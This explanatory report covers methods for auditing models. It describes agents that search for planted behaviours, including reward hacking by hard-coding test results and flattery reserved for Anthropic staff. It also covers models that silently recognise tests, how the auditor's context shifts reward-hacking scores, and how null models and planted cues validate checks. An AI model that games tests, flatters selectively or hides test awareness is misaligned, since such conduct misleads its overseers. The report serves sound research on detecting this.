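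The auditor was an *agent*, a language model that chooses its own next steps and can use tools. It ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. After questioning a model, the agent listed ten guesses, and the run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

*Black-box* tools work only with a model's inputs and outputs, while *white-box* tools also read or change its internal activity. The three best tools were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. Each used another language model to generate a wide variety of inputs and returned the results to the agent. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models easiest to audit, but lowered it by about 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against disclosure.

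Some tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder found features related to programming contests, but the agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Tools could also mislead the agent. One tool altered a model's internal activity to make its answers more honest, but the altered models often reported faults they did not have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

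In other cases, a tool helped the agent find the behaviour. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat. It succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it had a tool that got the model to produce examples of what users might write. In many of these examples, the user said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

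The scoring behind these success rates is lenient, because the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. In a real audit, someone would have to test all ten guesses. The behaviours were also narrow and deliberately introduced, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours that develop during ordinary training may be harder to find. But a more capable agent might make better use of the same tools.

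### When the auditor's context changes the score

In Petri, a widely used auditing tool, one language model acts as the auditor. It invents a situation, plays the user and simulates the surroundings, while the model under test responds. Judge models then score how strongly a given behaviour appeared. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested whether these scores depend on what the auditor has read beforehand.

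They looked at three behaviours in programming tasks. One was *reward hacking*, which they define as using unintended workarounds to complete impossible tasks. In some runs, they gave the auditor a real software project as inspiration, and in others, records of the tested model's behaviour on a related benchmark. The table shows the average reward-hacking scores on a scale from 1 to 10, with about 20 runs per entry.

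| Auditor | Model under test | Nothing extra | Software project | Earlier records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 could therefore appear almost free of reward hacking or extremely prone to it, depending on the auditor and what it had read. A follow-up experiment cast doubt on whether the records helped by teaching the auditor about the model's weaknesses. Giving the auditor only the benchmark's abstract produced most of the same increase in scores, probably because the abstract gave it a clearer idea of what to look for. When the researchers described reward hacking differently, the records no longer raised the scores, but software projects still lowered them in three of the four pairings.

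Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower scores. The project may have limited the range of tests the auditor came up with, or the more realistic setting may have made the tested model less likely to cheat. If realism reduced cheating, the lower scores are probably a better guide to everyday use, but if the project restricted the auditor, the audit may have missed a real weakness.

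Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on the other two behaviours, which were giving in to a user's pressure to accept bad code and complying with harmful instructions. The choice of auditor still affected the scores. Without extra material, DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 5.7 for giving in to pressure with GPT-5.6 Sol as the auditor and 7.4 with Grok 4.5. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors in a pilot study. Anyone who compares two models, or two versions of one model, should at least keep the auditor, its instructions and its reading material the same.

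### Translating internal activity into text

Methods that rely on a model's writing may become less informative as models improve. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team explains that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it out. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey writes that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's internal activity.

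One way to inspect this activity is to translate it into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how to do this with two language models. The first turns a list of activations into a written description, and the second reconstructs the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

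They used the tool before the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and found signs that the model had recognised some situations as tests without saying so in its answers. They confirmed such findings with other methods. This confirmation matters because the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or readable. Even a correct description, like a probe, shows only what the activations encode, not whether the model uses that information.

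### A small audit of a fine-tuned model

A beginner can combine the before-and-after comparison with a test of paired inputs. Suppose a shop has fine-tuned an open language model to approve or refuse refund requests and write the replies. The shop's developer still has the original model and can get help from a colleague. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The developer writes down what the fine-tuning was meant to change. After reading 50 of the training examples, the developer also lists other habits the model could have picked up, such as long apologies or a preference for polite customers.
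2. Both models answer the same 200 prompts with the same settings. Half are refund requests and half are unrelated questions. The developer reserves 100 of the prompts, with some of each kind, and has the original model answer these a second time.
3. The developer compares the answers to the other 100 prompts and describes up to five differences, with only one claim in each. One might be that the fine-tuned model apologises more.
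4. For each reserved prompt, the colleague sees the two models' answers in random order and uses one description to guess which came from the fine-tuned model. Guessing blindly would give about 50 correct answers out of 100. With five descriptions, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, and a description passes if the colleague gets at least 63 right. As a control, the colleague repeats the task with the two sets of answers from the original model, where the result should be close to 50.
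5. The developer writes 200 new refund requests in a polite and a blunt version, with the same facts in both, and gives them to the fine-tuned model. The original model decides on the same pairs, to show whether any preference was there before the fine-tuning.

Suppose the fine-tuned model's decision differs in 24 of the 200 pairs, with 18 favouring the polite version and 6 the blunt one. Politeness then raises the approval rate by (18 − 6)/200, or 6 percentage points. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.023. This would be significant if politeness were the only attribute tested, but testing three attributes lowers the threshold to 0.05/3, or about 0.017. The developer should repeat the test on new requests before reporting a preference. Reading the replies in the 24 pairs can also show whether any give the customer's tone as a reason.

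An audit of this size can easily miss rare behaviour. A habit that appears in 1% of conversations has a 13% chance of being absent from all 200 answers, and one or two cases would be easy to overlook. A habit that depends on who is asking may never appear if all the prompts come from the same kind of customer, so the developer should vary the customers as well as the questions.

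## Testing the checks on models with known answers

A check can miss a cue that the model uses, or report one that it does not. Nobody can detect these errors on an ordinary classifier, because nobody knows beforehand which cues it uses. The makers therefore try each check on some models that they have trained to rely on a cue and others that cannot have learned it.

### Planting a cue

A *planted cue* is a cue that someone deliberately ties to a label during training. Adebayo and colleagues used tags, stripes and blur. The example below uses invented numbers to show how the makers of the fracture classifier could plant one.

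1. They copy the training data and paint out the hospital's tag. Otherwise the network could rely on the tag and have little reason to learn a second easy cue.
2. They add a small grey square to 90% of the X-rays with a fracture and 10% of those without. In the test data they put it on half the X-rays in each class, so that it predicts nothing there.
3. They train a new classifier with the same design and settings as the original.
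4. They paste the square into some test X-rays, paint it out of others, and compare the effects with those of control edits. This confirms that the new classifier relies on the square.
5. Someone who has not been told about the square runs the check and writes down every cue it points to.

The fourth step is necessary because models do not learn every cue in their data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a flaw in artificial training data that a classifier could detect but that language models trained on the data did not measurably rely on. One of the five sound classifiers that Bolaños and colleagues trained also failed to learn its cue. A clock sound accompanied every dog sound in its training recordings, yet the classifier's average recall was 0.79 with the clock and 0.80 without it. The researchers rightly left this classifier out when they counted the shortcuts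 their method found.

The editing procedure needs a separate test, because its own results cannot show that it works. The makers can give the X-rays random labels and put the square on most of those labelled "fracture". If a network trained on these does well on new X-rays prepared in the same way, it must be using the square, because nothing else predicts the label.

### Reporting a detection rate

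Suppose the makers plant a different cue in each of ten classifiers, confirm that each classifier relies on its cue, then use saliency maps and find seven of the cues. The detection rate is 70%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 40% to 89%. If the cue were the same grey square in all ten classifiers, the test would show only how well the maps find grey squares.

The rate also depends on how hard the cues are to find. If the makers found all five bright squares but only two of five faint textures, they should report the two results separately. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes a useful range of cues for chest X-rays and skin photographs: faint noise over the whole image, a square in a fixed place, and a square that moves. It also varies how closely each cue follows the label, which can matter as much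 as the cue's appearance. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers put a patch on some training images of dogs and later added it to pictures of ships. Their method traces a prediction back to parts of the training images. When more of the dog images carried the patch, the method's highlighting for the ships was more concentrated on the patch in those training images.

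### Planted cues and natural ones

A check that finds planted cues may do worse on natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve language models reviewed computer-chip designs for bugs. They missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which language models had written, but only 9 of 504 that researchers had planted in the same designs. Planted bugs typically changed one visible symbol, while real ones were in code generated to look right. Natural cues in medical images can be just as hard to notice. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites brain-scan classifiers that relied on signs of a patient's sex or race that people could not see.

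Planting a behaviour can also leave traces that make it too easy to detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 language models, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose, such as to teach it false facts about baking cakes. The fine-tuning shifted the models' internal activity even on unrelated web text, and words decoded from the shift often revealed the topic. An automated investigator given this information identified the broad purpose more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too.

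The damage can also work in the other direction. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models with hidden decision rules, using a method that preserved more of their general ability. One of the nine tools they tried, which reads likely words from internal activity, improved most on the models whose general ability had recovered most. They recommend checking that a planted model shows the behaviour when the cue is present and not otherwise, keeps its general abilities, and still produces natural text and internal activity. They also suggest averaging its weights with those of the original model:

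new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × planted weights.

Lowering q from 1 towards 0 makes the model more natural but weakens the planted behaviour. The makers could test a check at several values of q to see how weak the behaviour can get before the check misses it.

### The dead salmon

The opposite test uses a *null model*, one known to lack the learned feature, so a sound check should find nothing. In the best-known example, from neuroscience, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling (*Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*). They divided the scan into 8,064 small volumes and tested each for a difference in signal between the photographs and the rest periods. Sixteen passed a threshold of p < 0.001,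 including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity.

With that many tests, chance alone would produce about eight such results if the test's assumptions held. After a correction for multiple tests, none of them remained, even at a much looser threshold of 0.25. The study won an Ig Nobel Prize, and Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* says the study changed how researchers think about these corrections.

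*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the demonstration on an untrained BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged its activations over each sentence. Some summary measurements correlated with whether the review was positive, at p < 0.05 without correction. A simple probe also predicted the review's sentiment better than guessing.

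The correlations would probably disappear after correction, but the probe succeeds for a different reason. Random layers keep much of the information in their input, as in the untrained fracture classifier. In a larger experiment, the researchers trained probes on every layer of a trained BERT and of 100 random copies. The probes on every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none of their results were statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies.

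The paper separates four kinds of failure:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the seed, the sample or the settings, or ignores how many tests someone ran.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the model badly. A list of single cues, for example, cannot describe a classifier that responds only to two cues together.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
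- *Claim mismatch*: the quantity measured is not the one the claim is about, as when someone reports an accurate probe as evidence that the network computes a property.

Ordinary statistics can handle estimation error, and null models detect much of the claim mismatch. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deepest problem. If two groups of neurons can each produce the answer alone, an analysis may name either group, and more data of the same kind will not help us choose between them.

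### Choosing a null model

Different null models answer different questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes several.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| The same design with random weights | Would the result appear without any training? |
| Trained word embeddings, random layers above them | Do the later layers add anything to what the words already reveal? |
| One block of layers reset to random weights | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
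| One layer's activations, randomly rotated | Does the result depend on individual neurons? |
| The trained model with shuffled labels | Would the procedure find a pattern where there is none? |
| A copy saved partway through training | Did the result arise later in training? |

The second null model changed how the results of a test on place names should be interpreted. A probe could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the embeddings of its name alone, explaining about 45% of the variation. It still explained about 38% after the embeddings had passed through random layers. The trained final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so training had added something, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

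Some null models are too easy to beat. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physical equations and looked inside them for physical quantities. Shuffling a quantity across space destroys its smoothness, so every smooth quantity passed that test. *PhysSAE* instead used untrained networks and networks trained on other equations, and counted a result only if it exceeded 95% of the results from these. An untrained fracture classifier would also be a poor null model for input edits, because it may give nearly the same answer to every X-ray. A better null model is a classifier trained on X-rays with all the tags painted out, which recognises fractures but has never seen the tag. If pasting in the tag changed about 43% of its correct answers too, the result for the original classifier would mean little.

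To turn such comparisons into a p-value, the makers run the check on B null models and compute

p = (1 + number of null results at least as large as the real one) / (B + 1).

With 20 null models the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048. This is cheap when the null models need no training.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of test. In the first, the researchers built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder on them. All four explained 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, mainly the most common ones. In the second, they used a real language model to compare ordinary autoencoders with versions in which important parts stayed random or nearly random.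 On a measure of how easily features can be described in words, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and the ordinary ones 0.90. A high score on that measure is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

Passing a null test is not enough either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tested a common method of naming such features after the word on which they are unusually active. The method rejected all 16 null features. The researchers then ablated (removed) 405 of the accepted features and measured whether the model became worse at predicting the named word in particular. It did for 45% of them, compared with 0.5% of comparable control features. The names carried real information, but more than half lacked support from ablation. Some of those names may still have been right, because ablation can miss a feature's effect when another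 part of the model compensates.

### What a positive result is worth

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, combine the two tests in a *likelihood ratio*:

Λ = P(positive result if the claim is true) / P(positive result if the claim is false).

The odds of the claim after the check are the odds before it multiplied by Λ. Suppose a check reports a cue in 7 of 10 planted models and in 1 of 10 null models, so Λ is 7. If the makers thought there was a 50% chance that their classifier used the tag, a positive result raises that probability to 88%. If the check had instead reported the cue in 6 of the 10 null models, a positive result would raise it only to 54%.

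The ratio for a negative result is (1 − 0.7)/(1 − 0.1), or one third. A negative result would therefore lower the probability that the classifier uses the shortcut from 50% to 25%, which is still too high to call it free of the shortcut. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) likewise treats a failed test as leaving a claim "not established", because the model may use the cue in a way the test did not cover. All these figures are rough when they come from ten models of each kind.

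### Repeating the analysis

A result should also hold under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a different random seed, another sample of X-rays or another reasonable setting. Rerunning the analysis on the same model with these changes tests whether the result depends on how the analysis was done, while retraining the model with a new seed tests whether the result holds for other models trained the same way.

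Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, show how much retraining alone can change. They fine-tuned a small language model several times with different seeds and recorded which internal features tended to be active together. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common), the fine-tuned versions differed from the original by about 0.06 and from one another by about 0.036. Someone who compared the original with only one fine-tuned version could easily have mistaken accidents of that run for general effects of fine-tuning. The type of graphics processor also affected the results, and the researchers withdrew a conclusion about another training method after finding that processor differences could explain it.

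The analyst's choices can matter more than the seed. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts would write compatible statements about the same model. It used GPT-2 small, an early language model, on the task of working out who receives something, as in "Anna and Tom were at the park, and Tom gave the ball to". Software searched for the circuit responsible and wrote up each result as a standard statement of which layers mattered and how many parts were involved.

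Mahale varied seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation, the measure of success and the seed, and took every option from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a statement. The *flip rate* is the probability that two of these, drawn at random, disagree:

F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of combinations that gave statement c, and N is 7,561. It came to 73.2%. The commonest statement, with 41.1% of the total, attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in the early layers. The next, with 28.5%, attributed it to a few parts, mainly in the late layers. Fixing the measure of success lowered the flip rate to 59.4%, while fixing the seed hardly changed it. An analyst who had repeated the search with new seeds only would have thought the result stable.

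Mahale calls the two most common statements contradictory, and as descriptions of where the behaviour is located, they are. But the circuits behind them also differ in size, and the few most important connections could lie late in the network while most of the lesser ones lie early. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and by layer alone, the flip rate fell to 27.1%, against 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore agreed more often than random circuits did, though analysts would still disagree in more than a quarter of cases. The 73.2% figure also counts every combination of settings equally, whereas real analysts would probably favour a few defaults.

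The study covers one small model and one task, so its percentages may not apply to larger models. They are also weak evidence about simpler checks, because painting out a tag involves fewer choices than searching 32,491 connections for a circuit. The makers can still use the study's method by painting out the tag with black, with the surrounding background and with a blur, on each of two samples of X-rays, and reporting all six results.

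### Pitfalls of negative controls

Null models used as controls have to go through the whole analysis, including the choice of what to report. Suppose a check gives a false alarm on 2% of null models, and a model's makers run 20 independent versions of the check and report the most striking result. The chance of a false alarm is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%. If they run the null models through only one version, they will still believe the chance is 2%.

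A clean control may be impossible to build. Doctors apply a plaster cast because a bone is broken, so it is hard to collect X-rays that lack the fracture but keep everything that usually comes with one. Kamitani and Shirakawa suggest then using several imperfect controls and seeing which limits they have in common.

A badly designed control can contain the cue it is supposed to lack. If painting out the tags leaves faint rectangles, the "tag-free" classifier can learn the rectangles. A check may then correctly show that the classifier responds to the corner where the tags were, and the makers would mistake this for a false alarm.

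The false-alarm rate also depends on the conditions under which it was measured. A rate measured on new X-rays of the same patients may not hold for new patients, and is even less likely to hold at another hospital. The makers should state the null model they used and the data they ran it on.

### One day and one computer

A beginner can train a small network, or keep a pretrained one fixed and train only a new final layer, which often takes minutes. The second option works only for cues that the fixed network encodes. A minimum set of tests would be:

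1. Write down the whole check, including its settings, what counts as finding a cue, and how to choose which results to report.
2. Train three models: one with an obvious planted cue, one with a faint one, and one with neither. Confirm with input edits that the first two rely on their cues.
3. Have a script rename the three models at random, and run the check on each without knowing which is which.
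4. If the check looks inside the network or uses saliency maps, run it on 20 copies with random weights as well.
5. Repeat the check on the real model with a new seed, a second sample of data and two other reasonable settings, and keep every result.

Two planted models are too few to estimate a detection rate. If the check finds the obvious cue and misses the faint one, the beginner should report that instead of "50%". If there is time to plant more cues, a few faint ones would probably be the most useful, since a check that finds only obvious cues adds little to what the beginner can see by looking at the images.

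## Matching the wording of a finding to its evidence

A model's makers can run every check correctly and still mislead readers by how they word the result. For example, "The classifier uses the tag" is a claim about cause and effect, and a probe that reads the tag from the network's activity does not support it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level does not by itself support a claim on a higher level. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies these levels to research on the inside of language models, but the levels work equally well for simpler checks.

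### Three levels of causal evidence

*Association* means that two things tend to occur together. *Intervention* means changing one thing and observing whether another changes. A *counterfactual* describes how a single past case would have turned out if one thing had been different.

The fracture classifier, whose numbers are invented, gives the answer "fracture" for 464 of the 500 tagged X-rays and 37 of the 500 untagged ones. This is an association, a difference of 85 percentage points between P(answer | tag) and P(answer | no tag). Much of the difference comes from the fractures themselves, because most tagged X-rays show one. When the makers paint out the tag on X-rays with a fracture, the share of "fracture" answers falls by only 40 points. Pearl writes the result of such a change as P(answer | do(no tag)), where "do" marks something the experimenter sets rather than observes. Treating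 the association as the tag's effect would overestimate that effect about twofold.

A counterfactual question is whether the classifier would have missed a particular patient's fracture if the X-ray had carried no tag. Such questions are hard in medicine because nobody can both treat and not treat the same patient. A classifier that always gives the same answer to the same file is easier to study, since its makers can paint out the tag and run it again. But the result applies only to that file and that edit. It doesn't show what would have happened at another hospital, where the machine and positioning would also have differed. If a language model's answer changes after an edit, the cause may only be randomness in how it generates text.

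| Level | Checks |
|---|---|
| Association | Counts of cue and label, baselines, errors by subgroup, slices, saliency maps, probes, features from sparse autoencoders |
| Intervention | Input edits, shuffled columns, paired inputs for language models, ablation |
| Counterfactual | One edited input, run again with everything else fixed; tests of whether a part was necessary in a particular case |

Saliency maps fit the table least well. Joshi and colleagues place them on the first level, even though a gradient is the effect of a very small change to a pixel, which sounds like an intervention, and occlusion does change the image. Their reasons are that the scores depend on choices like the baseline and describe one input at a time. They suggest moving up a level by averaging the effect of a stated change over many inputs, as the makers do when they paint out the tag on 450 X-rays.

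Comparing a language model before and after fine-tuning is an intervention on its training. It can show that the fine-tuning changed the model's behaviour, but not which training examples caused the change.

Evidence on the right level can still leave several explanations open. When researchers replace the activity of some part of a network and the output changes, they have shown that changing that part is enough to change the output. Other parts might do the same, and the model might manage without this one, so the experiment doesn't justify calling the part "the mechanism", as researchers often do. The tag is a simpler example of the difference between being sufficient and being necessary. Pasting it in turned 43% of correct "no fracture" answers into false alarms, so the tag is often enough to produce the answer "fracture". But the classifier found 261 fractures after the makers had painted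 out the tag, so it often doesn't need the tag to find a fracture.

### A study of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how often the wording of research papers suggests a higher level than their methods reach. It covered 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, published between 2021 and 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, read each paper, copied out the claims and gave each one a level for its method and a level for its wording. A codebook set the wording level by typical expressions: "predicts" and "is decodable" for association; "mediates" and "is sufficient for" for intervention; and "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" for the third level.

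Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 had wording no stronger than the method supported, 76 had wording one level too high, and 23 had wording two levels too high. This means 53.5% of the claims (95% interval about 44% to 63%) could be read as stronger than the evidence permitted. Wording one level too high typically came from replacing internal activity and then writing that a part "performs" a task. Wording two levels too high typically came from using a probe and then writing "encodes". Lack of space does not seem to be the reason, because the share was 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere in the papers.

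The figure depends heavily on which model classifies the claims. Seven language models from several companies applied the same codebook to the same claims, and the share with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Claude Opus 4.5 itself found a gap in 42% when it worked from a fixed prompt, without the tools and human oversight of the first round. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the wording, below the 0.6 that the researchers had set in advance as substantial agreement. All seven models assigned the same wording level to only about a third of the claims. Even perfect agreement would not have shown that the classifications were correct, because the models probably learned the field's conventions from the same papers.

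The codebook is also debatable. It puts "encodes" on the third level, while the checklist in the same paper treats "X encodes Y" as a claim of association. Many researchers use the word informally to mean that a probe can read something, and some of the gaps would disappear if it were taken that way. Joshi and colleagues tried a milder correction. They counted 12 claims as free of a gap because the problem lay only in a conventional verb or in the word "the", which lowered the share of claims with a gap to 47%.

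The study asks readers not to cite the figure as evidence that findings in the field are untrustworthy. It measured what a hurried reader could take from a sentence, and a hedge such as "may encode" did not lower a claim's level. One of its examples is a paper whose wording went beyond its method, although several groups had replicated its results. The safest conclusion is that loose wording is common, and that a writer who uses a word like "encodes" should define it where it first appears.

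### A checklist for one finding

The paper ends with a practitioners' checklist of seven items. Applied to the probe for the hospital's tag, it would read roughly as follows.

1. *What did the makers measure?* The accuracy of a linear probe for the tag, on one layer's activations and on held-out X-rays.
2. *What level of evidence does the method give?* Association.
3. *What level does the claim need?* "A probe can read the tag from this layer" needs association. "The classifier uses the tag" needs intervention.
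4. *Is the method's level at least as high as the claim's?* It is for the first sentence but not for the second. The makers can add an experiment, such as painting out the tag, or weaken the sentence.
5. *Which alternatives remain?* The probe may be responding to the look of images from that hospital's machine.
6. *What did the makers vary to test robustness?* The random seed and the split of the data, for example.
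7. *Where does the result apply, and where does it stop?* To this classifier, this layer and X-rays from these hospitals.

The fourth item catches many overclaims, but not all. "Training taught the classifier to encode the tag" is unsupported, because the probe was almost as accurate on an untrained copy. Yet the sentence might seem to pass the fourth item if "encode" only means that a probe can read the tag. Someone using the fifth item would notice the problem only if they thought of the untrained copy as an alternative explanation.

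### Does it matter why a method works?

Joshi and colleagues argue against a pragmatic position that Neel Nanda and colleagues put forward in 2025. Nanda and colleagues say researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to their final goal, and judge a method by how well it does on those tasks more than by whether it has found the true structure inside the model. This position has much in its favour. Scores such as how accurately a sparse autoencoder reconstructs activity can be high even if its features mean little, while a practical test can show that the method doesn't work. If the makers only want an alarm for X-rays that have a tag, an accurate probe is enough, and they don't need to know whether the classifier uses what the probe reads.

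The objection is that success on a test task may not carry over to new conditions. Joshi and colleagues cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. They say that researchers who know which assumptions a result depends on can predict such failures before anyone relies on the method. But checking those assumptions can be harder than testing the method on data from another hospital, and a pragmatist would also recommend that test.

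The two sides differ less over wording than they seem to. "The alarm caught 97% of tagged X-rays at these hospitals" is a practical result and makes no claim about mechanism. In the study of 186 claims, papers on applied or production systems had the lowest average share of gaps, 35%, compared with 64% for papers that searched for circuits. Joshi and colleagues cite two papers as examples of good wording, and one of them, by Kramár and colleagues, is about probes that monitor a system in production. A writer overstates a practical success by describing it as a discovery about how the model works.

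### The four parts of a claim

A finding should state the claim, how strongly the makers assert it, where it applies and what evidence supports it. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (Li, 2026) similarly divides a claim into a hypothesis, a strength, a boundary and a modal status (whether something is so or only may be so), and treats the evidence separately. If a claim is stronger than its evidence, the writer can collect more evidence, weaken the claim, narrow its boundary or change "is" to "may be".

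Narrowing a claim is sometimes better than weakening it. "The tag may affect the classifier" is weaker than "the tag affects the classifier", but it is just as vague about which X-rays it covers. "The tag affects the classifier's answers on X-rays from these hospitals" keeps the full strength but specifies which X-rays are covered, so it fits the evidence from the edits much better.

Li also recommends pairing each claim with a stronger one that the evidence does not support. The table does this for five checks on the fracture classifier. The numbers and the results for the saliency maps and the ablation were invented for this report.

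| What the makers did | Sentence it supports | Sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Compared errors by tag and label | "In this test set, the classifier found 98% of tagged fractures and 56% of untagged ones." | "The classifier misses fractures because the tag is absent." |
| Pasted the tag into 450 untagged X-rays without a fracture | "Pasting in the tag turned 189 of 441 correct answers into false alarms." | "The classifier recognises this particular hospital's tag." |
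| Made saliency maps with the trained classifier and an untrained copy | "The tag stood out in the trained classifier's maps but not in the untrained copy's." | "The classifier based its answers on the tag." |
| Trained a probe on one layer | "A probe read the tag with 97% accuracy, and with 94% accuracy from an untrained copy." | "The classifier learned to represent the tag and uses it." |
| Gave a few neurons the output they have when the tag is painted out | "This lowered the probability of a fracture about as much as painting out the tag did." | "These neurons are the classifier's tag detector." |

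Several sentences in the last column may well be true, but they need evidence from other checks. To test the one about this particular hospital, the makers could replace the hospital's tag with another hospital's.

### Rewriting four sentences

The claim "The classifier diagnoses fractures by reading the hospital's tag" is too strong if the classifier still finds more than half of the fractures without the tag. A better version is: "Painting out the tag on 450 X-rays with a fracture lowered the number of correct answers from 441 to 261. Painting out a patch of the same size elsewhere lowered it to 437. The classifier relies partly on the tag."

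The sentence "At hospitals that do not print the tag, the classifier misses 44% of fractures" is also too broad. The makers measured this rate on 50 untagged X-rays from their own collection, and other hospitals may have different machines and patients. They could write, "In our test set, the classifier missed 22 of 50 untagged fractures (44%, with a 95% interval of 31% to 58%). We have not tested it at a hospital that never prints the tag."

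Caution can mislead too. If the makers write, "There may be some indication that the tag could potentially influence certain predictions," a hospital might reasonably install the classifier. But after the edits, the makers have no real doubt that the tag matters on these X-rays, so they should write, "The classifier uses the tag. On X-rays with a fracture, painting it out lowered accuracy from 98% to 58%." They are uncertain about other hospitals and other cues, and should say so. If every sentence carries the same "may" and "potentially", readers can't tell which results are solid.

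Finally, suppose the makers retrain the classifier, paint out the tag on 50 X-rays and see none of the answers change. They write, "The retrained classifier is free of shortcuts." But they tested only one cue on 50 images, so they should write, "Painting out the tag changed none of the retrained classifier's answers on 50 X-rays, so the true rate of changed answers is probably below 6%. We did not test other cues."

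### Findings of nothing

The 6% comes from asking how high the true rate could be without making the result very surprising. If the edit changes a share *p* of all answers, the chance that it changes none of 50 is (1 − p)⁵⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058.

If the true rate were higher than 5.8%, 50 unchanged answers in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this limit and gives 6% here. The upper end of the Wilson interval is slightly higher, at about 7%, because a two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error in each direction.

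A rate of 5.8% would matter to a hospital that took 10,000 comparable X-rays a year, because the tag could decide about 580 of the answers. To bring the bound below 2%, the makers would need 149 X-rays with no change, and to bring it below 1% they would need 299. They should therefore decide what rate would be acceptable before they choose the number of X-rays. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and drawn at random from the kind of X-ray the claim is about, so testing fifty obvious fractures would provide little evidence about faint ones.

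The bound covers only answers that change when the makers remove the tag, not shifts in probability or the effect of adding it. So the makers need to keep three statements apart:

- "Not tested" means that nobody ran a check that could have found the cue. This holds for plaster casts if the makers never edited one, and for a subgroup that contains no X-rays.
- "Not found by this check" means that someone looked and saw nothing. It should come with the upper bound or, for a check such as saliency maps, with the share of planted cues that the check finds.
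- "Absent" means that the classifier does not use the cue at all. Tests on a sample can hardly ever support this. The makers could say it if they cropped the corner with the tag out of every image before both training and use, provided nothing else in the image gave the tag away.

A p-value above 0.05 belongs with "not found", and the makers should give the interval with it.

### Agreeing with a conclusion but not with its evidence

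A company that examines its own AI models faces the same problem on a larger scale. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was also that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

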